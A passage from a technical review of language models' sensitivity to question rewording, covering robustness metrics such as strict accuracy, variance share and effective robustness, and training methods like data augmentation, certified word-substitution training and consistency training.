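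*Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) traced sensitivity to phrasing to a feature at layer 17 of a model that answers questions about medical images. But retraining layers 0 to 10 reduced the effect of paraphrasing by 86%, compared with 80% for layers 15 to 19, so the layers where the sensitivity is found may not be the best ones to retrain.

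### What scale, wider data and reasoning should change

More varied training data should make more wordings familiar and teach a model how misspelled words are used. It could also increase memorisation, because a larger collection is more likely to contain the test. Haller and colleagues found little sign that coverage alone solves the problem, since models were not reliably more robust to edits in subjects whose original statements were more familiar to them. However, this compares different subjects, so testing the effect of coverage directly would require training models on the same facts with different numbers of phrasings.

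Larger models are not always less sensitive to wording, although they should have learned more rare words and stored more facts. *Perturbed examples reveal invariances shared by language models* (Rawal and Toneva, 2024) found that large models were robust to many of the same harmless edits as smaller models, and to some that only large models were robust to. But in Haller and colleagues' study, hidden states did not become steadier with size. The separation between true and false statements fell fastest in the 70-billion-parameter Llama, although its stated judgements of truth were slightly more robust than those of smaller versions. In Faghih and colleagues' study, larger Qwen3 models lost about as much accuracy on reworded GSM8K problems as smaller ones, though faulty paraphrases may have hidden an effect of size.

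Reasoning should help with several of the causes. A model can restate a question in more familiar terms, reassemble a broken word, or calculate an answer it would otherwise have to remember. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated some of the team's earlier tests on o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. o1 did about equally well on common and rare versions of the original tasks, but when two of the tasks were made harder, it again did better on the common version. Its accuracy also still depended heavily on the probability of the answer. On shift ciphers such as rot-13, it ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely.

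Token counts also showed differences in difficulty that were barely visible in accuracy. o1 was right 100% of the time when making acronyms from the first letters of words, a common task, and 99.9% of the time when using the second letters, a rare task, but the rare task took far more tokens. An unfamiliar version of a task can therefore require more reasoning with almost no loss of accuracy, and the model may start to make mistakes if a user limits how long it can reason.

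## How to score robustness

To test an explanation of why wording matters, researchers need a score that separates the effect of wording from other reasons for a changed answer. They use many scores, and the same answers can look consistent by one and inconsistent by another. The table shows a model's results on five questions, each in its original wording and three rewordings, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

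| Question | Original | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Wording 4 | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 75% |
| C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 75% |
| D | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 25% |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 60% | 60% | 60% | 40% | 55% |

These 20 results give the following scores:

| Score | What it measures | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Original accuracy | Questions right in the original wording | 60% |
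| Average accuracy | Right answers out of all 20 | 55% |
| Majority accuracy | Questions right in most wordings | 60% |
| Best-case accuracy | Questions right in at least one wording | 80% |
| Strict accuracy | Questions right in every wording | 20% |
| Spread | Accuracy in the best wording minus accuracy in the worst | 20 points |
| Disagreement rate | Questions right in some wordings and wrong in others | 60% |
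| Mismatch rate | Questions whose original result differs from the most common one | 0% |

The mismatch rate is zero even though the model's result depends on the wording for three of the five questions.

"Flip rate" can also be defined in several ways. The model got A, B and C right in the original wording. Faghih and colleagues compare the original result with the most common one, which gives a flip rate of 0% for these three questions. A second definition counts a question as flipped if the model gets at least one rewording wrong, which gives 67% because this happens for two of the three questions. A third counts each reworded answer separately, which gives 22% because two of the nine are wrong.

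### The share of variation due to wording

The 20 results vary because some questions are harder for the model than others, and because its result on one question can change with the wording. Romanou and colleagues separate the two sources. Let θᵢ be the share of wordings in which the model gets question i right, N the number of questions and A the average accuracy. Then

A(1 − A) = (1/N) Σ (θᵢ − A)² + (1/N) Σ θᵢ(1 − θᵢ).

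The left side is the total variance of the results. On the right, the term with (θᵢ − A)² is the variance between questions, and the term with θᵢ(1 − θᵢ) is the average variance within a question. For the five questions, this gives

0.2475 = 0.135 + 0.1125.

Wording therefore accounts for 0.1125/0.2475, or 45%, of the variance. Romanou and colleagues measure brittleness by this share. The share was about half for most of the open models they tested and over a quarter for the two commercial ones.

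The share can be large even for a model that rarely makes mistakes. Suppose two models each answer 100 questions, each in ten wordings. The strong model gets one wording wrong on each of ten questions and everything else right. The weak model answers 50 questions correctly in every wording, 30 in none, and 20 in half.

| | Strong model | Weak model |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 99% | 60% |
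| Total variance | 0.0099 | 0.24 |
| Variance within questions | 0.009 | 0.05 |
| Share due to wording | 91% | 21% |

The share makes the strong model look over four times as brittle as the other, even though the strong model's results vary much less with wording. The variance within questions ranks the two models correctly.

Guessing also produces a high share, because a model that picks one of four options at random has the same chance of getting each question right, so nearly all its variance is within questions. Romanou and colleagues found that wording accounted for over half of the variance on both MMLU and GPQA, and suggested that many models had reached a similar level on these benchmarks. That explanation is less convincing for GPQA, whose science questions are so difficult that some of the weaker models may have been close to guessing.

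Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger (2024), in *How Often Are Errors in Natural Language Reasoning Due to Paraphrastic Variability?*, had earlier proposed the same share. Their main score, however, is paraphrastic consistency, the probability that a model's results on two paraphrases of a question are both right or both wrong:

P_C = 1 − 2 × (1/N) Σ θᵢ(1 − θᵢ).

For the five questions, the agreement rate is 1 − 2 × 0.1125 = 77.5%. This formula includes pairs in which the same wording is drawn twice, and these always agree. With only four wordings, including them raises the rate noticeably, from 70% for pairs of different wordings to 77.5%.

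For a model with accuracy A, the lowest possible consistency is 1 − 2A(1 − A), which it reaches if it gets every question right in the same share of wordings. For the five questions, that minimum is 50.5%. The strong model in the example scores 98.2%, barely above its minimum of 98.0%, while the weak model scores 90% against a minimum of 52%. A user would still find the strong model more consistent, so a study should report both accuracy and consistency.

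Srikanth and colleagues applied the score to 1,000 commonsense problems with 7,782 paraphrases written by people. RoBERTa, the most accurate model they tested, had a consistency of about 90%. On three of the four sets of problems, it was more consistent on paraphrases written by language models than on those written by people. The human paraphrases changed the words and sentence structure more, so tests that use only machine-written paraphrases may overstate how robust models are. But the human paraphrases could be quite loose. The researchers allow "The man got a discount" to become "The man saved 10% with a coupon", which adds information.

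### Scores for the size of a change

Some studies report the performance drop rate, the fraction of its original score that a model loses when questions are reworded. The rate is 1 − p/o, where o is the score on the original wording and p is the average score over the rewordings. *A Novel Metric for Measuring the Robustness of Large Language Models* (Ackerman, Rabinovich and colleagues, 2024) points out that this rate treats gains and losses unequally. A fall from 0.8 to 0.1 gives 0.875, while a rise from 0.1 to 0.8 gives −7.

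The rate is also undefined when the model gets the original question wrong but a rewording right, as with question D. Studies that average the rate over questions leave such cases out, so their averages count only losses. In the five-question example, the average without D is 17%, but the model's accuracy fell from 60% to 53.3% on the rewordings, a relative loss of 11%.

Ackerman and colleagues propose using Cohen's h, a standard measure of the difference between two proportions, divided by π so that it runs from −1 to 1:

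h = (2/π) × (arcsin √p − arcsin √o).

This gives −0.39 for questions B and C, 0.39 for D, and 0 for A and E. The average is −0.08, but the average size of the change, ignoring direction, is 0.24. Ackerman and colleagues found a similar pattern for Llama 3 70B on a set of factual questions. The signed average was −0.04 and the absolute average was 0.15, because most of the changes cancelled out. But an absolute change can never be negative, so a confidence interval above zero, which they count as significant, doesn't by itself show that wording matters.

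All these scores record only whether an answer is right. They can't distinguish a model that gives the same wrong answer to every wording from one that gives a different wrong answer each time. Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2024), in *POSIX*, use the probabilities of the model's replies instead. Let yⱼ be the reply to wording xⱼ, and Lⱼ its length in tokens. For n wordings, their index is

ψ = 1/(n(n − 1)) × Σᵢ Σⱼ (1/Lⱼ) |log P(yⱼ | xᵢ) − log P(yⱼ | xⱼ)|.

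The prompt sensitivity index POSIX measures how much the probability of each reply changes when another wording replaces the one that produced it, so it can detect a difference even when the answer stays the same. If a model gives the same one-token answer to two wordings, with a probability of 0.9 for one and 0.6 for the other, the index is 0.41, the natural log of 0.9/0.6.

This makes the index sensitive to small effects, but harder to interpret. For eight models on MMLU, it ranged from 0.81 to 1.67 when Chatterjee and colleagues changed the layout of the prompt, and from 0.11 to 0.83 when they paraphrased the question. A new layout can change how a model writes its answer, such as "A" or "(A)", so some of the difference between these ranges may come from formatting rather than a change in which option the model chose. The index also requires the probability of any given reply, which many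 commercial systems don't provide.

### The number of wordings

As a tester adds wordings, strict accuracy falls and best-case accuracy rises. A model with an independent 95% chance of answering each wording correctly will get all ten wordings of a question right about 60% of the time.

Two studies can still be compared if both report strict accuracy for the same number of wordings. Suppose a model gets c of a question's n wordings right. The chance that k wordings picked at random from the n are all right is

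C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Averaging this over the questions gives the expected strict accuracy for k wordings. A similar calculation gives best-case accuracy. For the five questions, the results are:

| Wordings tried | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict accuracy | 55% | 40% | 30% | 20% |
| Best-case accuracy | 55% | 70% | 75% | 80% |

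The gap between them grows from 0 to 60 points without any change in the model. A study with 20 rewordings per question could use this method to report strict accuracy for five rewordings as well as for all 20. Comparing the five-rewording figure with one from another study is fair only if both studies use the same questions and similar kinds of rewording.

### Random variation

A model that samples its answers can get a question right once and wrong the next time, even when the wording is the same. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls this prediction noise, as distinct from data noise, which comes from the choice of test questions. When Wang compared pairs of models on many benchmarks, prediction noise was typically larger than data noise.

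Prediction noise can look like sensitivity to wording, so a tester has to run each wording several times and subtract the variance between runs. Suppose the variance of 0.1125 within questions came from a large test with one answer per wording, and that repeated runs of the same wording had an average variance of 0.08. Wording would then account for only 0.0325, or 13% of the total variance instead of 45%.

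Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt once, so they call their estimate of the variance due to wording an upper bound. Faghih and colleagues used settings under which a model gives the same answer each time. That removes most of the randomness but hides how close the model was to answering differently. If a model gives the right answer a probability of 51% and a wrong one 49%, almost any edit could reverse its choice.

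### Comparing two scores

When a model answers the same questions in two wordings, the two scores are not independent, because hard questions tend to be hard in both. A paired test takes account of this. The usual choice for right and wrong answers is McNemar's test, which ignores the questions whose result stayed the same. Let b be the number that went from right to wrong, and c the number that went from wrong to right. If rewording had no effect on average accuracy, b and c would differ only by chance, and

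z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

would usually lie between −2 and 2.

Suppose accuracy on 1,000 questions falls from 90% to 88%. If 40 answers became wrong and 20 became right, z is 2.6, which is good evidence of a real fall. If 90 became wrong and 70 became right, z is only 1.6. A test that treats the two scores as coming from different sets of questions gives 1.4 in both cases.

McNemar's test doesn't show whether individual answers are stable. In the second case, z is lower because more answers changed: 160 instead of 60.

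The same reasoning applies to comparing two models. Wang gives the example of two models that each solve about half of the 164 programming problems in HumanEval. An unpaired test can reliably detect a difference of 11 points, and a paired test can reliably detect a difference of 8. If the tester also averages over many answers to each problem, a paired test can detect a difference of 2 to 4 points.

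Testing 100 questions in ten wordings each doesn't give 1,000 independent observations, because the ten results for a question tend to be similar. To account for this in a confidence interval, the tester can draw 100 questions at random from the original set, allowing repeats, and keep all ten wordings of each question together. The tester then recalculates the score and repeats the process thousands of times. The middle 95% of these scores give an approximate 95% confidence interval.

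### Errors in the scoring

A program or model that marks answers will sometimes make mistakes, and strict accuracy magnifies them. Suppose a model answers every wording correctly, but the scorer wrongly rejects 2% of its answers at random. With ten wordings per question, strict accuracy will be about 82% instead of 100%. Between any two wordings, about 4% of questions will appear to flip between right and wrong.

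Checking a random sample of all answers can miss this problem, because 98% of the marks are correct. It is better to check the answers that appear to have flipped, both from right to wrong and from wrong to right. Removing only the false losses would make the model look more robust than it is. The same check can also find rewordings that changed the correct answer. Checking can make a large difference, as it did when people reviewed the violations reported by metamorphic tests.

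### Effective robustness

The scores so far describe how one model's answers vary. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) introduced effective robustness to measure whether a model does better under distribution shift than its ordinary accuracy would predict. In the paper's example, one model's accuracy falls from 80% to 75% and another's falls from 90% to 76%. The second model is still slightly more accurate after the shift, but it lost 14 points instead of 5.

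To measure effective robustness, a researcher first tests many ordinary models on both the held-out set and the shifted set, then fits a trend that predicts shifted accuracy from held-out accuracy. If β(x) is the prediction for a model with held-out accuracy x, the effective robustness of a model f is

ρ(f) = Acc_shifted(f) − β(Acc_held-out(f)).

If the trend predicts 70% and a model gets 74%, its effective robustness is 4 points. A second model that gets 78% where the trend predicts 79% has an effective robustness of −1 point, even though its accuracy is higher than the first model's.

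Taori and colleagues fitted the trend after converting each accuracy x to its logit, log(x/(1 − x)). This made the relationship close to a straight line and kept the predictions from going above 100%. The next table uses an invented trend in which the shift lowers the logit by 1.

| Held-out accuracy | Predicted shifted accuracy | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 59.5% | 20.5 points |
| 90% | 76.8% | 13.2 points |
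| 95% | 87.5% | 7.5 points |

Models that follow this trend exactly all have an effective robustness of zero, but the more accurate ones lose fewer points. A smaller drop in accuracy is therefore not enough to show that a new model is more robust than an old one.

A change to a model can also raise its effective robustness while making it worse. Taori and colleagues took image classifiers trained to resist adversarial examples and tested them on sets of near-identical video frames, counting only the worst result in each set. On one collection of videos, the classifiers' effective robustness averaged 6.7 points, but their accuracy under the shift averaged 8.5 points lower than that of the same type of network without that training. They beat the trend only because their ordinary accuracy had fallen so much. Taori and colleagues therefore also require positive relative robustness, the change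 in accuracy under the shift compared with the original model.

The method works only when held-out accuracy usefully predicts accuracy on the robustness test. It would not have worked for the 100 copies of BERT that D'Amour and colleagues tested, because their held-out accuracy was almost unrelated to their accuracy on HANS.

A model that beats the trend on one shifted test set may not do so on another. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) checks this by fine-tuning language models, removing the part of each shifted score that ordinary accuracy predicts, and correlating what remains across test sets. A strong positive correlation would suggest a general kind of robustness. If the correlation is weak, results on one shift reveal little about results on others.

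### Question answering on new sources of text

Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, tested more than 100 models on new versions of SQuAD. They repeated the original procedure for collecting questions as closely as they could, using passages from Wikipedia and three other sources. The table shows the average drop in F1 from the original test. The last column gives the slope of the trend, which is the gain on the new test for each point gained on the original.

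| Source of passages | Models' loss | People's loss | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 1.5 | 2.7 | 0.92 |
| *New York Times* | 3.8 | 0.1 | 1.02 |
| Reddit | 14.0 | 2.9 | 1.19 |
| Amazon reviews | 17.4 | 3.0 | 1.36 |

Miller and colleagues used the new Wikipedia questions to test whether years of competition on SQuAD had produced models that did well only on its test questions. They found no evidence of this. Gains on SQuAD carried over almost completely to new questions from the same source, as they should if held-out testing works. The models' scores fell much more on questions from Reddit or Amazon. Human scores fell only about 3 points there, so harder questions don't fully explain the models' losses.

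The slopes also show why raw losses can mislead. On Amazon reviews, BiDAF lost 21.0 points and a large BERT model lost 11.9, a difference of 9.1. But BERT's held-out score was 15.5 points higher. With a slope of 1.36, the trend predicts that a model with that head start would lose 0.36 × 15.5 = 5.6 fewer points. More than half of BERT's apparent advantage in robustness therefore reflects its better held-out score.

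These results come from new questions about new passages. No question appeared in two wordings, so the drops in score measure the effect of distribution shift rather than oversensitivity.

*Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues, 2022) extended the comparison to over 350 models and 15 other question-answering datasets. Most fine-tuned models followed a single trend, regardless of size or architecture. Two training methods designed to improve robustness did not raise models noticeably above this trend.

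The models that did beat the trend had little or no training on SQuAD. Some received only the question and passage, and others also had a few solved examples in the prompt. When Awadalla and colleagues fine-tuned GPT models on more SQuAD examples, from 16 to 1,024, effective robustness fell. But beating the trend did not make models more useful on the other datasets, because the best fine-tuned model did about as well on them as the best model given solved examples, and scored over 10 points higher on SQuAD.

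### When the training data are unknown

A model that has never trained on SQuAD has no special advantage on it, so its SQuAD score isn't really a held-out score. This can make the model appear robust. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) demonstrated the problem with image classifiers in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*. Some classifiers had trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, and others on YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs. They tested both groups on the same shifted set. The YFCC models seemed more robust when ordinary accuracy was measured on ImageNet, but the ImageNet models seemed more robust when it was measured on YFCC.

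In each case, the unfamiliar test lowered a group's ordinary accuracy, which lowered the prediction and made the group's shifted accuracy look impressive. Shi and colleagues' solution is to predict shifted accuracy from both tests at once. If x and y are a model's accuracies on them, the prediction is

logit β(x, y) = w₁ logit(x) + w₂ logit(y) + b,

where the researcher fits w₁, w₂ and b to many models. In a similar comparison between ImageNet and a smaller image collection, the apparent advantage of the ImageNet models on one shifted set shrank from 3.9 points to 0.6.

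This solution requires a held-out test for each source of training data, which outsiders can't build for a large language model whose developer doesn't disclose its data. Contamination can also distort effective robustness. Suppose two models each score 85% on reworded questions, but one scores 88% on the originals and the other, which has memorised some of the answers, scores 95%. The second model will have lower effective robustness because the trend predicts a higher score on the reworded questions for a model that scores higher on the originals.

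For such models, the trend still describes how scores on the original test usually relate to scores on the reworded one. A model above the trend scores higher on the reworded test than is usual for its original score. This could mean that it copes better with rewording, or that its training included less material resembling the original benchmark.

### What a study should report

A study of robustness to rewording should report:

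- who or what wrote the rewordings, how many there are per question, and how many in a checked sample kept the correct answer
- original accuracy, average accuracy, and strict accuracy for a stated number of wordings
- changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right, as separate figures
- how often results change when the model gets the same wording again, with the settings used
- the variance within questions as well as its share of the total
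- confidence intervals from paired comparisons that keep all the wordings of a question together
- how many apparent flips people checked, and how many were real
- for effective robustness, which models set the trend and what is known about their training data
- the result for every question in every wording, so that others can calculate the scores they need

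## Training for robustness and what counts as a gain

Once a search has found rewriting rules that cause errors, a developer can apply those rules to the training data, add the results to the original examples and retrain the model. Ribeiro and colleagues did this in 2018 with two models, using four rules for picture questions and 16 for film reviews, each accepted by at least 20 of their 26 experts. They then checked whether the faults remained by applying the same rules to held-out examples that the models had answered correctly.

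| Model | Errors on rule-altered examples, before | Errors on rule-altered examples, after | Ordinary errors, before | Ordinary errors, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture questions | 12.6% | 1.4% | 44.4% | 45.7% |
| Film reviews | 12.6% | 3.4% | 22.1% | 21.3% |

Retraining with a new random seed would change the ordinary error about as much, so the repair hardly reduced accuracy. But the same rules produced both the extra training examples and the test, so a model could do well on the test by learning to treat "colour" like "color" and "Which" like "What", without becoming more robust to other rewordings. The experiment shows that retraining fixed the listed faults. To find out whether a model has become more robust in general, researchers have to test it on kinds of change that were absent from its training.

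### Holding out types of change

Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020), in *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, ran such a test on BERT's tendency to ignore word order. They swapped the subject and object in MNLI sentences and paired each original with its swapped version. For example, they paired "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" with "16 El Grecos contain this small collection", which does not follow from it. They added at most 1,215 such pairs to 297,000 ordinary training examples. The table shows BERT's accuracy on HANS examples in which the second sentence reuses words from the first but does not follow from it.

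| Construction in HANS | Among the added examples? | Without them | With them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | Yes | 19% | 100% |
| Prepositional phrase ("the judge behind the manager") | No | 41% | 89% |
| Relative clause ("the banker who the tourists saw") | No | 33% | 83% |
| Passive | No | 1% | 13% |

Accuracy on MNLI stayed at 84%. Adding sentences with shuffled words and random labels did not help, so the benefit came from the swaps, not just from extra data. Min and colleagues conclude that BERT had already learned much about sentence structure in pretraining and needed only a few examples to start using it. Passives were an exception, perhaps because BERT had never learned them well enough.

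Other training sets transfer less widely. In *Checking HATECHECK*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2022) fine-tuned BERT on HateCheck, a behavioural test suite for hate speech detectors. Its 3,728 cases fall into 29 narrow categories, such as hate expressed by negating a positive statement, and these form 11 broader classes, such as negation. When the researchers left one narrow category out of training, accuracy on it still improved. Accuracy also improved when they left out a group targeted by hate, but this is less impressive because the suite uses the same templates for every group. When they left out a whole class, accuracy on it did not improve, and the models got worse at classifying real tweets.

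Luz de Araujo and Roth (2023), in *Cross-functional Analysis of Generalisation in Behavioural Learning*, repeated the experiment with the CheckList suites for three tasks. Each score below is the harmonic mean of the share of suite tests passed and ordinary held-out accuracy, so it is low if either is low. The models in the last four columns trained first on ordinary data and then on a mixture of ordinary data and suite tests.

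| Task | No suite training | All categories in training | Category held out | Class held out | Test type held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 72.9 | 93.9 | 90.0 | 80.4 | 71.9 |
| Duplicate questions | 74.7 | 94.3 | 79.2 | 75.9 | 75.3 |
| Reading comprehension | 67.6 | 89.8 | 68.2 | 63.5 | 62.9 |

Testing only on familiar categories would show a gain of about 20 points on every task. For reading comprehension, nearly all of that gain disappears on new categories.

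Training on one category can even teach a model the wrong answer for another. "Is Natalie dating Sophia?" and "Is Sophia dating Natalie?" are duplicates, but "Is Matthew lying to Nicole?" and "Is Nicole lying to Matthew?" are not. A model trained only on pairs of the first kind may learn to label any two questions as duplicates if they differ only in the order of the names.

When ordinary examples were left out of the second stage, the share of SQuAD reading comprehension questions answered exactly right fell from 84.6% to 3.8%, even though the model still passed most of the suite. Some models had learned to answer ordinary questions and invariance tests with a useless reply, such as the first word of the passage or a full stop. Such a reply is enough to pass an invariance test.

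### Automatic attacks and human edits as training data

Developers often train a model on the output of automatic attacks, hoping to prepare it for inputs that people write. In *Break it, Imitate it, Fix it*, Sinha, Balashankar and colleagues (2023) tested this approach on ANLI, which has three rounds of human-written examples. They started with a large BERT model trained on ordinary inference data and the first round of ANLI, then added machine-made variations of the first-round examples to the training data and measured accuracy on all three rounds.

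| Added training data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.1% | 32.5% | 29.4% |
| TextFooler's word substitutions | 24.1% | 27.9% | 30.3% |
| BERT-Attack's word substitutions | 35.1% | 29.0% | 31.3% |
| Imitations of the human writers | 48.2% | 39.1% | 40.2% |
| Imitations steered towards the intended label | 50.1% | 43.4% | 39.9% |

To make the imitations, Sinha and colleagues fine-tuned a text-generating network on the human examples from the first round. Training on its output improved accuracy on examples people wrote in later rounds, while training on word substitutions did little for the third round and reduced accuracy on the other two. Wrong labels don't fully explain the difference. Only 39% of the unsteered imitations had the right label, compared with about half of the TextFooler examples, yet the imitations were more useful.

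The gains are modest in absolute terms. With three possible labels, guessing would score about 33%. On the later rounds, the original model did no better than that, and the best model scored about ten points higher. Training on the imitations also lowered accuracy on ordinary inference data. Because ANLI's writers were trying to fool a model, the results don't show how the training would affect ordinary rewordings.

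People can also write training examples that target undersensitivity. In 2020, Divyansh Kaushik, Eduard Hovy and Zachary Lipton asked online workers to reverse the sentiment of film reviews with as few edits as possible. Each review and its revision share nearly everything except the sentiment, so incidental words are less useful for predicting sentiment when a model trains on both. These pairs are called counterfactually augmented data. One network trained only on the originals scored 79.3% on original reviews and 55.7% on revised ones, and adding the revisions to the training data largely closed this gap.

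The evidence on other data is mixed. Sentiment models trained on the pairs often did better on reviews from other sources. But William Huang, Haokun Liu and Samuel Bowman tested the method on SNLI the same year and found that models trained on the augmented data generalised no better than models trained on an equal number of ordinary examples. Nitish Joshi and He He later suggested that this is because editors tend to change the same few kinds of words, so a model may learn to rely on those and neglect other words that also carry meaning.

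### Certified training for word substitutions

Training on examples can't cover every combination of synonyms, since a sentence has about 60 million versions if ten of its words have five substitutes each. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019), Robin Jia and colleagues instead calculated limits on the model's output that hold for all the versions at once.

Suppose a simple classifier gives each word a score and calls a review positive if the total is above zero. If "great" and its permitted substitutes score between 1.2 and 2.3, and "film" and its substitutes score between −0.1 and 0.2, the total for "great film" can't fall below 1.1. Every combination is therefore positive, so none needs to be tested separately. In a neural network, the method tracks the lowest and highest possible value of every number through each layer. If the correct label's lowest score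 is still above every other label's highest score, the method certifies the example. The network is trained to keep these ranges narrow enough to certify its answers.

On long film reviews, models trained this way kept 75% accuracy under a word-substitution attack, compared with 8% for ordinary training and 35% for training on examples with random word substitutions. The calculated ranges can be wider than any real combination of substitutions would produce, so a review without a certificate may still be safe.

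The certificate covers every combination of the listed substitutes in one text. It doesn't cover typing errors, deleted words, a new sentence structure or a synonym missing from the list. Its value also depends on the list being right. If "girl" is listed as a substitute for "kid", the certificate guarantees that the model will ignore a change that can matter.

Chen, Ji and Evans (2022) measured this danger in *Balanced Adversarial Training*. They note that the range method scales poorly to large pretrained networks, so they used SAFER, another certified method, which inserts random synonyms throughout training. They then attacked BERT on MNLI with synonyms and with antonyms. A synonym attack succeeds if the model changes its answer, and an antonym attack succeeds if the model keeps its answer after the attack replaces a word with its opposite.

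| Training | Ordinary accuracy | Synonym attack succeeds | Antonym attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.0% | 36.6% | 57.5% |
| Random synonyms (SAFER) | 83.8% | 10.6% | 63.3% |
| Synonyms and antonyms | 84.7% | 25.7% | 34.3% |

SAFER made BERT less oversensitive but more undersensitive, a trade-off that Tramèr and colleagues had proved can arise when a model learns to ignore small changes. For RoBERTa, the antonym attack's success rate rose further, from 55.9% to 67.2%. The last row shows Chen and colleagues' remedy, which trains the network to represent a sentence similarly to its synonym version and differently from its antonym version. It reduced both faults but provided less than half of SAFER's protection against synonym substitutions. Its training used the same kinds of substitution as the attacks, so the objection to the 2018 repair also applies to it.

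### Consistency training for language models

Large language models can be trained on their own answers, without labelled ones. Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues (2025), in *Flip-Flop Consistency*, had a model answer each question with 4 to 15 prompt templates. If more than half of the answers agreed, they treated the majority answer as correct and trained the model to give it with every template. Where the model was unsure or disagreed with the majority, they also moved its probabilities towards those under the templates where it was most confident.

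Across 11 datasets, agreement between templates rose by an average of 11.6 points for Qwen2.5-3B, and the average F1 score rose by 8.9. Training on the majority answer alone produced almost the same gains. The results varied widely between datasets:

| Dataset | F1 before | F1 after | Agreement before | Agreement after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANLI, round 1 | 39.2 | 58.4 | 52.3% | 78.9% |
| Inference (RTE) | 77.9 | 81.6 | 85.1% | 93.4% |
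| Who a pronoun refers to (WSC) | 42.4 | 41.7 | 74.3% | 75.2% |
| Whether a word has the same sense twice (WiC) | 11.5 | 10.0 | 85.0% | 87.0% |

On the last two, the model became slightly more consistent and slightly less accurate, as one would expect if the majority answer is often wrong.

The gains carried over to templates left out of training and to other datasets, where agreement rose in 64 of 80 combinations of training and test set. But every test changed only the template, and none introduced typing errors or reworded the question. Hejabi and colleagues also chose answers by comparing label probabilities, which can exaggerate the effect of templates. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the model learning the expected form of answer.

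Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-R1*, trained a model on difficult paraphrases. They first used reinforcement learning to teach a small model to write varied paraphrases that kept a question's meaning, as judged by DeepSeek-V3. They then rewarded it only for paraphrases that also made another model answer wrongly. Finally, they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on such paraphrases of SimpleQuestions, a set of short factual questions, paired with the correct answers.

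To test the result, they had four models write eight paraphrases of each question and discarded those that changed the meaning. The table shows Qwen3-8B's accuracy on SimpleQuestions before and after fine-tuning.

| Who wrote the test paraphrases | Average accuracy | Strict accuracy | Best-case accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trained paraphraser | 21.2% → 26.4% | 6.1% → 16.9% | 38.3% → 35.4% |
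| DeepSeek-V3 | 21.6% → 26.3% | 5.7% → 18.3% | 42.0% → 36.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 22.2% → 26.7% | 6.3% → 18.7% | 41.2% → 35.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 24.5% → 27.4% | 10.8% → 19.1% | 40.8% → 35.9% |

Strict accuracy rose whichever model wrote the paraphrases. It also rose by 3.3 to 4.5 points on PopQA, a different set of factual questions. Best-case accuracy fell, so the training mainly made the model's answers more uniform.

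Training one paraphraser took about 224 GPU-hours (28 hours on eight GPUs) before the fine-tuning of Qwen3-8B began. Neither of these training methods adds computation when the finished model answers a question.

### Asking in several wordings and pooling the answers

A user who can't retrain a model can ask the same question in several wordings and take the most common answer. In Faghih and colleagues' study, this recovered some of the accuracy lost to rewording but rarely beat the original wording. GPT-4.1's most common answer was right on 38.4% of SimpleQA questions and 90.9% of MATH-500 problems, compared with 38.3% and 94.4% for the original wording alone. A vote over six wordings requires writing the paraphrases and generating six answers.

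Faghih and colleagues also tried a method that uses less compute, in which the model writes paraphrases and then a single answer in one reply. On a sample of SimpleQA, six of seven models gave more correct answers with this method, but all six also gave more wrong answers because they declined fewer questions. The last column below shows correct answers as a share of the questions each model attempted.

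| Model | Correct | Wrong | Correct when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 39.4% → 41.8% | 50.0% → 50.2% | 44% → 45% |
| GPT-3.5 | 9.2% → 12.3% | 39.5% → 68.2% | 19% → 15% |
| Qwen3 8B | 2.7% → 4.0% | 48.3% → 76.3% | 5% → 5% |
| GPT-4o | 20.9% → 18.4% | 25.5% → 18.9% | 45% → 49% |

For most models, then, self-paraphrasing seems to have changed how often they guessed more than how well they recalled facts. GPT-4.1's small gain is the most convincing because its wrong answers hardly increased.

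Pooling ratings across paraphrases doesn't remove all inconsistency either. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* averaged models' ratings of a robot's performance over several paraphrases of its instruction, which reduced the errors, but some ratings still switched between failure and success. Training a model with a penalty for ratings that varied between paraphrases also made it more consistent and accurate, without requiring several queries per rating.

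### A test for a real gain

A higher score after training can have several explanations besides greater robustness. A convincing study rules them out by meeting six conditions:

- The gain appears on types of change absent from training. Otherwise the model may have learned only the listed edits.
- Accuracy on the original inputs does not fall, as it did on SQuAD when the second stage of training left out ordinary examples.
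- Undersensitivity does not rise, as it did with SAFER. The study therefore needs edits that change the correct answer as well as edits that preserve it.
- The method compares well with a plain stronger model. Better models usually do better on reworded questions too, so a developer might gain more by switching models.
- The gain is larger than the variation between training runs.
- The comparison uses equal computation. A method that needs six answers per question should compete with six answers to the original wording, and extra training data with the same amount of ordinary data.

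In *RoParQ* (2025), fine-tuning on paraphrased questions made small models at least as consistent as much larger models without that training. Using the small model could save computation, but only if it is also accurate enough for the job.

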